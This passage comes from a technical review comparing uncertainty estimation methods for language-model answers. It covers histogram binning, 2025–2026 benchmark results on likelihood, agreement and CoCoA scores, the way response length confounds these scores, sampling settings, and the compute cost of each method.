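Huang and colleagues recommend histogram binning because it can change the order of the answers. Rabanser and Papernot say it preserves the order between scores, but advise against it because it destroys the order within each bin. Both descriptions are incomplete, because binning preserves the order of the bins only if their mean qualities already fall as uncertainty rises, which the procedure doesn't ensure. In either case, all the answers in a bin get the same score.

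Suppose each bin in the four-bin example holds ten answers, of which 9, 6, 7 and 3 are right, and a developer fits and tests the new scores on the same answers. Binning moves the third bin ahead of the second and reduces RCE from 1/6 to zero. Its effect on AUROC depends on how well the original score ordered the answers within each bin.

| Original order within each bin | AUROC before binning | AUROC after binning |
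|---|---|---|
| Every right answer ahead of every wrong one | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated to correctness | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Here, binning loses more than it gains if the original score orders more than 63% of the pairs within bins correctly. RCE improves either way, because its estimate uses only the bin averages.

The two studies' results are compatible. Huang and colleagues report RCE but not AUROC after binning, and Amit and colleagues report ECE and AUROC but not RCE, so semantic entropy on TriviaQA could have improved on RCE while getting worse on AUROC.

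The kind of bin probably matters too. With 20 bins that hold equal numbers of answers, only about one pair in 20 falls within a single bin. Turning a correctly ordered pair into a tie halves its contribution to AUROC, so the ties can lower AUROC by about 0.025 at most. Amit and colleagues used 5, 10 or 100 bins of equal width, which can hold very different numbers of answers. If 80% of both right and wrong answers fall into one bin near the maximum score, about 64% of the pairs become ties, and AUROC could fall by as much as 0.32. More bins help only if they divide that crowded range.

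A developer can avoid most of the loss by keeping the original score and using it to order answers within each bin. In the first row of the table, this would raise AUROC to 0.85, higher than either score alone. In the second row, it would leave AUROC at 0.75. Users would still see the binned percentage, and the program would use the finer order to decide which answers a person should check first.

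## Likelihood, entropy and consistency measures tested on the same answers

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a method and compare it with a few others. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 instead compare existing methods across several tasks. The best method depends on the task, the model and whether the model reasons before it answers.

### Reasoning helps agreement more than likelihood

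In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The four small models answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning.

The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3 4B. The self-check score is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's judgment of its answer.

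| Score | TriviaQA, answer only | TriviaQA, reasoning | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Self-check | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Degree | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| BSDetector | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

On TriviaQA, NLL outperformed the degree score by 0.09 when the model gave only an answer, but did worse by 0.23 when the model reasoned first. The eigenvalue score performed almost the same as the degree score throughout.

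NLL probably fell because it covered the reasoning as well as the answer. The calibration figures support this. With reasoning, the sequence probability had an ECE of 0.44 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on GSM8K, almost exactly the model's accuracy on each. The same happened with GPT-3's step-by-step answers, whose probability was practically zero. If the reasoning has 200 tokens and the answer has three, NLL mostly measures how predictable the wording of the reasoning was.

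The reversal did not occur in every model. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the degree score rose from 0.70 to 0.84 on TriviaQA with reasoning, while NLL stayed near 0.68. For the smallest Llama model, the degree score was 0.81 with or without reasoning, and NLL rose from 0.62 to 0.67. The degree score outperformed NLL for all three models when they reasoned, but NLL's performance fell sharply only for Qwen3 4B.

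Methods designed for reasoning did worse than simple agreement. Ou and colleagues tested four versions of CoT-UQ, which scores reasoning steps, and Topo-UQ, which compares the structure of several explanations. For Qwen3 4B, these methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.62 on GSM8K.

On HumanEval, the degree score for Qwen3 4B was slightly below chance in both settings, at 0.48 and 0.45. Two programs can do the same thing with very different code, so a measure of text similarity may fail to detect that they do. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so these figures have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way.

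### What the overall ranking leaves out

Ou and colleagues ranked the degree and eigenvalue scores first overall for answers without reasoning, and sequence probability second. The ranking averages seven measures over the four small models. The degree score's lead in AUROC came mainly from TriviaQA with the Llama models, where it reached 0.81 and 0.84, compared with 0.62 and 0.60 for NLL. On GSM8K, the two were level on average.

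The ranking leaves out DeepSeek-V3, for which the degree score was much less useful. Its AUROC was 0.57 on TriviaQA, 0.41 on HumanEval and 0.68 on GSM8K, where BSDetector reached 0.81. A larger model may repeat its wrong answers more consistently, as Tan and colleagues found, which makes those answers harder for agreement measures to detect. Ou and colleagues report no results for DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning.

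Three features of the evaluation also affect the ranking:

- Two of the seven measures are practically the same. The area under the risk–coverage curve is one minus the selective AUC, so the average counts that result twice.
- Some methods scored different answers. Qwen3 4B got about 4% of the GSM8K questions right without reasoning, so even a perfect ordering would have a selective AUC of only 0.17. The paper reports 0.31 for stated confidence and 0.38 for the self-check, which is possible only if the answers they scored were right more often.
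- The eccentricity score probably has the wrong sign. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was between 0.19 and 0.37 for the small models. Reversing it would give 0.63 to 0.81, in line with the other agreement scores. The results of Xiao and colleagues appeared to have the same problem.

Ou and colleagues also report that reasoning improved the ranking measures by 33% on GSM8K, averaged over models and methods. Much of that gain reflects better answers, because two of the three ranking measures rise with accuracy even if the uncertainty score is useless. Qwen3 4B's accuracy, for example, rose from about 4% to 83% with reasoning.

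### Whether the order of methods carries over

A developer who picks a method from a benchmark assumes that the best methods there will also be best elsewhere. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested this assumption with 46 methods on four tasks:

- RAGTruth has summaries, answers and descriptions based on supplied material. People marked the parts that the material did not support.
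- PreciseWikiQA has short questions about facts from Wikipedia.
- LongWiki asks for long answers, which a program splits into separate claims and checks.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things. The right response is to say that they are unknown.

The models were Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The researchers had to use these older models because RAGTruth's human labels are for responses that those models generated.

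To compare two settings, the researchers ranked the methods by performance in each and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, tau averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, it was 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

Without ties, the chance that two methods keep their order is $(1+\tau)/2$. If method A beats method B on one task, A would beat B on another task only about 55% of the time. On LongWiki, the order would hold for a different model about 85% of the time. A developer can learn more from a test on their own task with a different model than from a test on a different task with their own model.

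The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods, averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| NLL | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
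| Degree, from entailment | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Degree, from contradiction | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Self-certainty | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The two degree scores measure similarity differently. The first uses the chance that one answer implies the other, and the second uses the chance that the two answers do not contradict each other. The second did better on long answers. Two long answers about a person may cover different facts, so neither implies the other, but they can still be consistent.

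Agreement between samples was among the best signals on short factual questions, which fits the results on TriviaQA, but it was worse than chance on RAGTruth. For Mistral, the degree score from entailment had an AUROC of 0.29 on RAGTruth, so responses with errors tended to come from prompts where the samples agreed more. RAGTruth mixes three kinds of task, and this pattern would happen if one of them produced similar samples but many errors. Separate results for each task would show whether that is the reason.

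The bottom of the ranking was more stable than the top. Two methods were among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Both measure how unusual the model's internal state is compared with its state on training examples. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a model can produce a false statement without its internal state being unusual.

### Improving likelihood without more samples

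Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) had the highest average AUROC in the table, 0.67, and needs only one response. Ordinary likelihood is lower when different wordings of the same claim split the probability between them, and CCP corrects for this.

For each token, CCP takes the ten most probable alternatives, and a small language model classifies each one as preserving or changing the claim. Probability split between "big" and "large" should not count as uncertainty, because the claim is the same either way, but a split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" should count, because the claim changes. Semantic entropy similarly groups whole answers by meaning, whereas CCP works within a single answer.

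CCP beat NLL on three of the four tasks, by 0.01 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.06 on LongWiki and NonExistentRefusal, but lost by 0.03 on RAGTruth. This modest improvement over likelihood required no extra samples, although running the small language model also takes time.

Many of the better methods order responses similarly. Agnimo and colleagues computed rank correlations between the seven methods with the highest average AUROC. NLL, CCP and a version of CoCoA that uses NLL all had correlations of at least 0.78 with each other. CoCoA needs ten extra samples per question, so a developer who already has NLL might do much more computation for a similar ordering.

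A score based on the model's attention correlated with the number of tokens at 0.61. It adds up contributions from each token, so it may partly measure length. Eccentricity correlated only weakly with the other measures, which makes it a better candidate to combine with likelihood. However, Agnimo and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a combination would work.

### When length looks like uncertainty

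The number of tokens in a response had the best AUROC of any method on RAGTruth for the larger Llama 2 model, 0.75, even though it does not measure uncertainty. Of the model's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest fifth contained an unsupported statement.

The definition of an error explains at least part of this. A response counts as an error if any passage in it is unsupported, so a longer response has more chances to be one. If every sentence had the same independent 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would be errors. Length would then help predict which responses are errors, but not which sentences are unsupported.

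NLL also grows with length, so it can benefit from the same effect. On RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, where length was a strong signal, NLL had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.67, while perplexity, which averages over the tokens, had 0.44 and 0.43. To separate likelihood from length, Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth responses into five groups by length and tested the scores within each. NLL and CCP still had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral, but fell to about chance or below for both Llama models. Likelihood therefore contained information about Mistral's errors beyond length, while most of its apparent success with Llama came from length.

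The way answers are marked can create a similar effect even when length is unrelated to errors. Agnimo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Santilli and others, which found that length can bias both the uncertainty score and the measure of correctness. Counting tokens can then work about as well as much more elaborate methods.

Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 70% of each group are correct. An automatic marker compares them with short reference answers and wrongly rejects 40% of the correct long ones.

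| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 35 | 15 |
| Long answers | 21 | 29 |

A score that treats short answers as certain and long ones as uncertain would have an AUROC of 0.64 on these marks, but 0.5 against the truth. Part of this inflation would also appear in NLL's AUROC, and less of it in perplexity's. Including the number of tokens as a baseline, as Agnimo and colleagues do, makes such problems easier to notice.

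### What counts as a right answer

The definition of a good answer can matter as much as the accuracy of the marking. On LongWiki, precision $P$ is the share of the answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. Recall $R$ is the number of supported claims divided by 32, up to a maximum of 1. The quality score combines them:

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For AUROC, Agnimo and colleagues count an answer as an error if $F$ is below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.31, so $F$ is 0.48 and the answer counts as an error. An answer with 40 claims, half of them false, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.63, so $F$ is 0.56 and the answer does not count as an error. A measure that correctly gave the first answer a lower uncertainty than the second would have a lower AUROC as a result.

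The larger Llama 2 model made 19 claims per answer on average and Mistral made 39, so this rule affects Llama 2 more than it affects Mistral. The LongWiki results therefore measure how well a score predicts answers that are both accurate and full, not how well it detects false statements.

The choice of language model as grader had less effect. On PreciseWikiQA and NonExistentRefusal, a Qwen model and the original Llama model mostly agreed. On LongWiki, Qwen found fewer errors but ranked the answers similarly by quality, so the comparison between methods hardly changed. Ielanskyi and others (2025), cited by Agnimo and colleagues, found that the ranking of methods can differ substantially between word-overlap scores and language-model graders. Grades from two language models are probably more similar to each other than to word-overlap scores, because both models judge meaning.

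### How many samples, and at what temperature

Agreement measures also depend on how the answers were sampled. Agnimo and colleagues took ten samples at temperature 1. Hobelsberger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, with five samples for their agreement score and ten for CoCoA.

A lower temperature can hide differences between questions. For example, a model with two possible answers to each question might give the likelier one a probability of 0.99 on the first question and 0.90 on the second.

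| Temperature | All ten samples agree, first question | All ten samples agree, second question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 88% |

At temperature 1, ten samples will often show that the model is less certain about the second question. At 0.5, each question will usually get ten identical answers, so the two will tie. More samples would help separate them but would take more compute. At a very high temperature, the model's answers will vary even on questions it can answer.

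Hobelsberger and colleagues also compared five separate requests with one request that returned five answers. For their agreement score, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.79 either way. On SQuAD it was 0.76 with separate requests and 0.74 with one. Separate requests gave a better ECE on both datasets, with 0.13 against 0.16 on TriviaQA and 0.15 against 0.19 on SQuAD. A single request is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the number of calls if the scores are used only to rank answers.

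Beam search could replace random sampling. At each step, it keeps the few most probable partial answers, so it ends with several different answers and the probability of each. In the first section's Australian example, a search that kept three answers would return Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the disagreement with "Canberra" would be exactly 0.4. Ten random samples would estimate the same figure with a standard error of about 0.15.

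Beam search needs control over how the model generates text, which many commercial services don't offer. It may also return several near-copies of one sentence when answers are long, which would make the model look more certain than it is. Agnimo and Hobelsberger tested agreement scores from random samples, so their results don't show how much beam search would help.

### CoCoA, which multiplies likelihood by disagreement

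CoCoA combines the two main signals in this section. For an answer $y$ and $M$ further samples $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(M)}$, with a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(x,y)=-\ln P(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1-s(y,y^{(i)})\right)$$

In the Australian example, with ten samples split 6/3/1, the scores are as follows:

| Answer | NLL | Disagreement | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
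| Canberra | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Sydney | 1.20 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.9 | 2.07 |

Multiplying an answer's negative log-likelihood (NLL) by its disagreement with the samples gives a high score only when the answer is both improbable and different from the samples. If all the samples agree with the answer, the disagreement is zero, so the score is zero whatever the likelihood. Two questions with unanimous answers tie even if the NLL is 0.1 for one and 5 for the other. In practice, the similarity is rarely exactly 1, but likelihood still has very little influence on the score for unanimous errors, which agreement can't reveal. A weighted sum of the two parts would keep the likelihood information.

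Hobelsberger and colleagues tested CoCoA with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on about 500 questions from each of three datasets and 310 from SQuAD. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Dataset | ECE, likelihood | ECE, CoCoA | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.203 | 0.160 | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
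| GSM8K | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.838 | 0.786 |

They conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall and improves both calibration and discrimination. The table supports the first claim better than the second. CoCoA had the lower ECE on three datasets, but its average AUROC was 0.790, slightly below the 0.797 for likelihood alone. The gains on BoolQ and SQuAD are also too small to be reliable with so few questions.

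Even the calibration advantage may come mostly from how the scores are converted to confidences. Hobelsberger and colleagues cap the highest 2% of values, then map the lowest uncertainty to 1 and the highest to 0, without using which answers are correct. On BoolQ, likelihood's average confidence was 59% and accuracy was 79%, and this 20-point gap accounts for its entire ECE. CoCoA's average confidence was higher on every dataset, which improved its calibration on BoolQ and SQuAD, where accuracy was high. On TriviaQA, where accuracy was 61%, CoCoA was overconfident and had a worse ECE than likelihood.

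Agnimo and colleagues found the same pattern in AUROC. CoCoA with NLL reached 0.62 on RAGTruth, 0.73 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.61 on LongWiki and 0.60 on NonExistentRefusal. Compared with NLL alone, it was 0.02 higher on PreciseWikiQA and 0.05 higher on LongWiki, but 0.02 lower on RAGTruth and 0.07 lower on NonExistentRefusal. Across the eight datasets in the two studies, the extra samples did not consistently improve how well the measures told good answers from bad ones.

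Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest another combination for high-risk uses: taking the larger of the two uncertainties. This would flag an answer if either uncertainty was high, so it would withhold more answers but let fewer errors through. The two uncertainties would first need to be on a common scale.

Agnimo and colleagues also tested a combination of perplexity and the distance of the model's internal state from training examples. It converts both measures into ranks, which puts them on the same scale, and then merges them. Its AUROCs were the same as those of perplexity alone to two decimal places on all four tasks, so using ranks did not make the weak distance signal useful.

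### The same model with opposite results

Hobelsberger and Ou both tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TriviaQA without asking for reasoning. Their results point in opposite directions.

| Study | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Ou and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The agreement scores are similar, so most of the conflict is in the likelihood scores. The studies may have used different prompts, marking methods or model versions. If one prompt produced bare answers and another produced sentences of varying length, NLL's performance would drop much more than agreement's.

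In the first study, the likelihood and agreement columns describe different answers. The model was right on 61% of the questions scored by likelihood and 51% of those scored by agreement. The answers scored by likelihood and by CoCoA were nearly equal in accuracy on every dataset, so that comparison is sounder. A benchmark can remove this problem by producing one answer to each question and scoring it with every method. Agnimo and colleagues do this, and also use the same ten samples for nearly all the methods that need samples.

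The self-check's performance also varied between models. In Ou's tests on TriviaQA without reasoning, it was the best score for Qwen3 4B, at 0.86, but was close to chance for both Llama models, at 0.52 and 0.49. Agnimo and colleagues found averages between 0.42 and 0.51 on their four tasks. A developer would have to test a self-check on the model they plan to use before relying on it.

### Cost and access, including the ranking-based methods

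The table counts all the model calls needed for one question, including the answer, with the settings that the studies used.

| Method | Calls per question | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| NLL or perplexity | 1 | Probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 1 | Probabilities of ten alternatives at each step |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | Text |
| Self-check | 2 | Probability of "True" |
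| Degree, eigenvalue or counted semantic entropy | 11 | Text |
| CoCoA | 11 | Text and token probabilities |
| Pair-Rank | 5 | Text |
| Ranked voting (chooses an answer only) | 8 | Text |
| Relative confidence | 16 | Text, and other questions to compare |
| Agreement between repeated rankings | 21 | Text |
| Structural uncertainty | 25 | Text |
| Voting weighted by self-certainty | 64 in the main test | Probabilities of all tokens |

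Several agreement scores also need a second, smaller model. With ten samples, a degree score based on entailment takes 90 judgments, one for each ordered pair of answers. The other agreement scores take little extra computation once a developer has the samples.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation because calls differ in length. Suppose a solution takes 2,000 tokens and a comparison takes 100. Structural uncertainty would then generate 12,000 tokens per question, 10,000 for its five solutions and 2,000 for its 20 comparisons, while drawing 25 solutions would generate 50,000. But the model would also have to read about 80,000 tokens for the comparisons, since each prompt contains two solutions. Reading usually takes less computation than generating, so the method may need less than its 25 calls suggest, although still far more than likelihood.

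Most ranking-based methods need only text, so they can be used with services that don't provide token probabilities. The main alternatives on those services are stated confidence and agreement between samples. Hobelsberger and colleagues used five samples for their agreement score, which takes the same number of calls as Pair-Rank. The ten-sample scores in the table take about twice as many calls, and relative confidence and structural uncertainty take more than any of these.

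None of the three benchmarks includes Pair-Rank, relative confidence, structural uncertainty or agreement between repeated rankings. The closest measure tested is self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues use to weight votes. Agnimo and colleagues tested the score without the vote, and its average AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.56 on the four tasks. This result doesn't show whether the weighting works, because it compares scores across different questions, while the vote ranks responses to the same question.

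The evidence for the ranking-based methods therefore comes mostly from the researchers who proposed them. The main exceptions are the test of Pair-Rank on video clips, where it had the worst calibration, and the study of pairwise choices by Steyvers and colleagues, which did not turn the choices into ratings. Each method's developers also chose their own baselines. For example, Chaudhury and colleagues compared structural uncertainty with answer entropy from five samples, but not with the degree score or CoCoA on the same number of calls.
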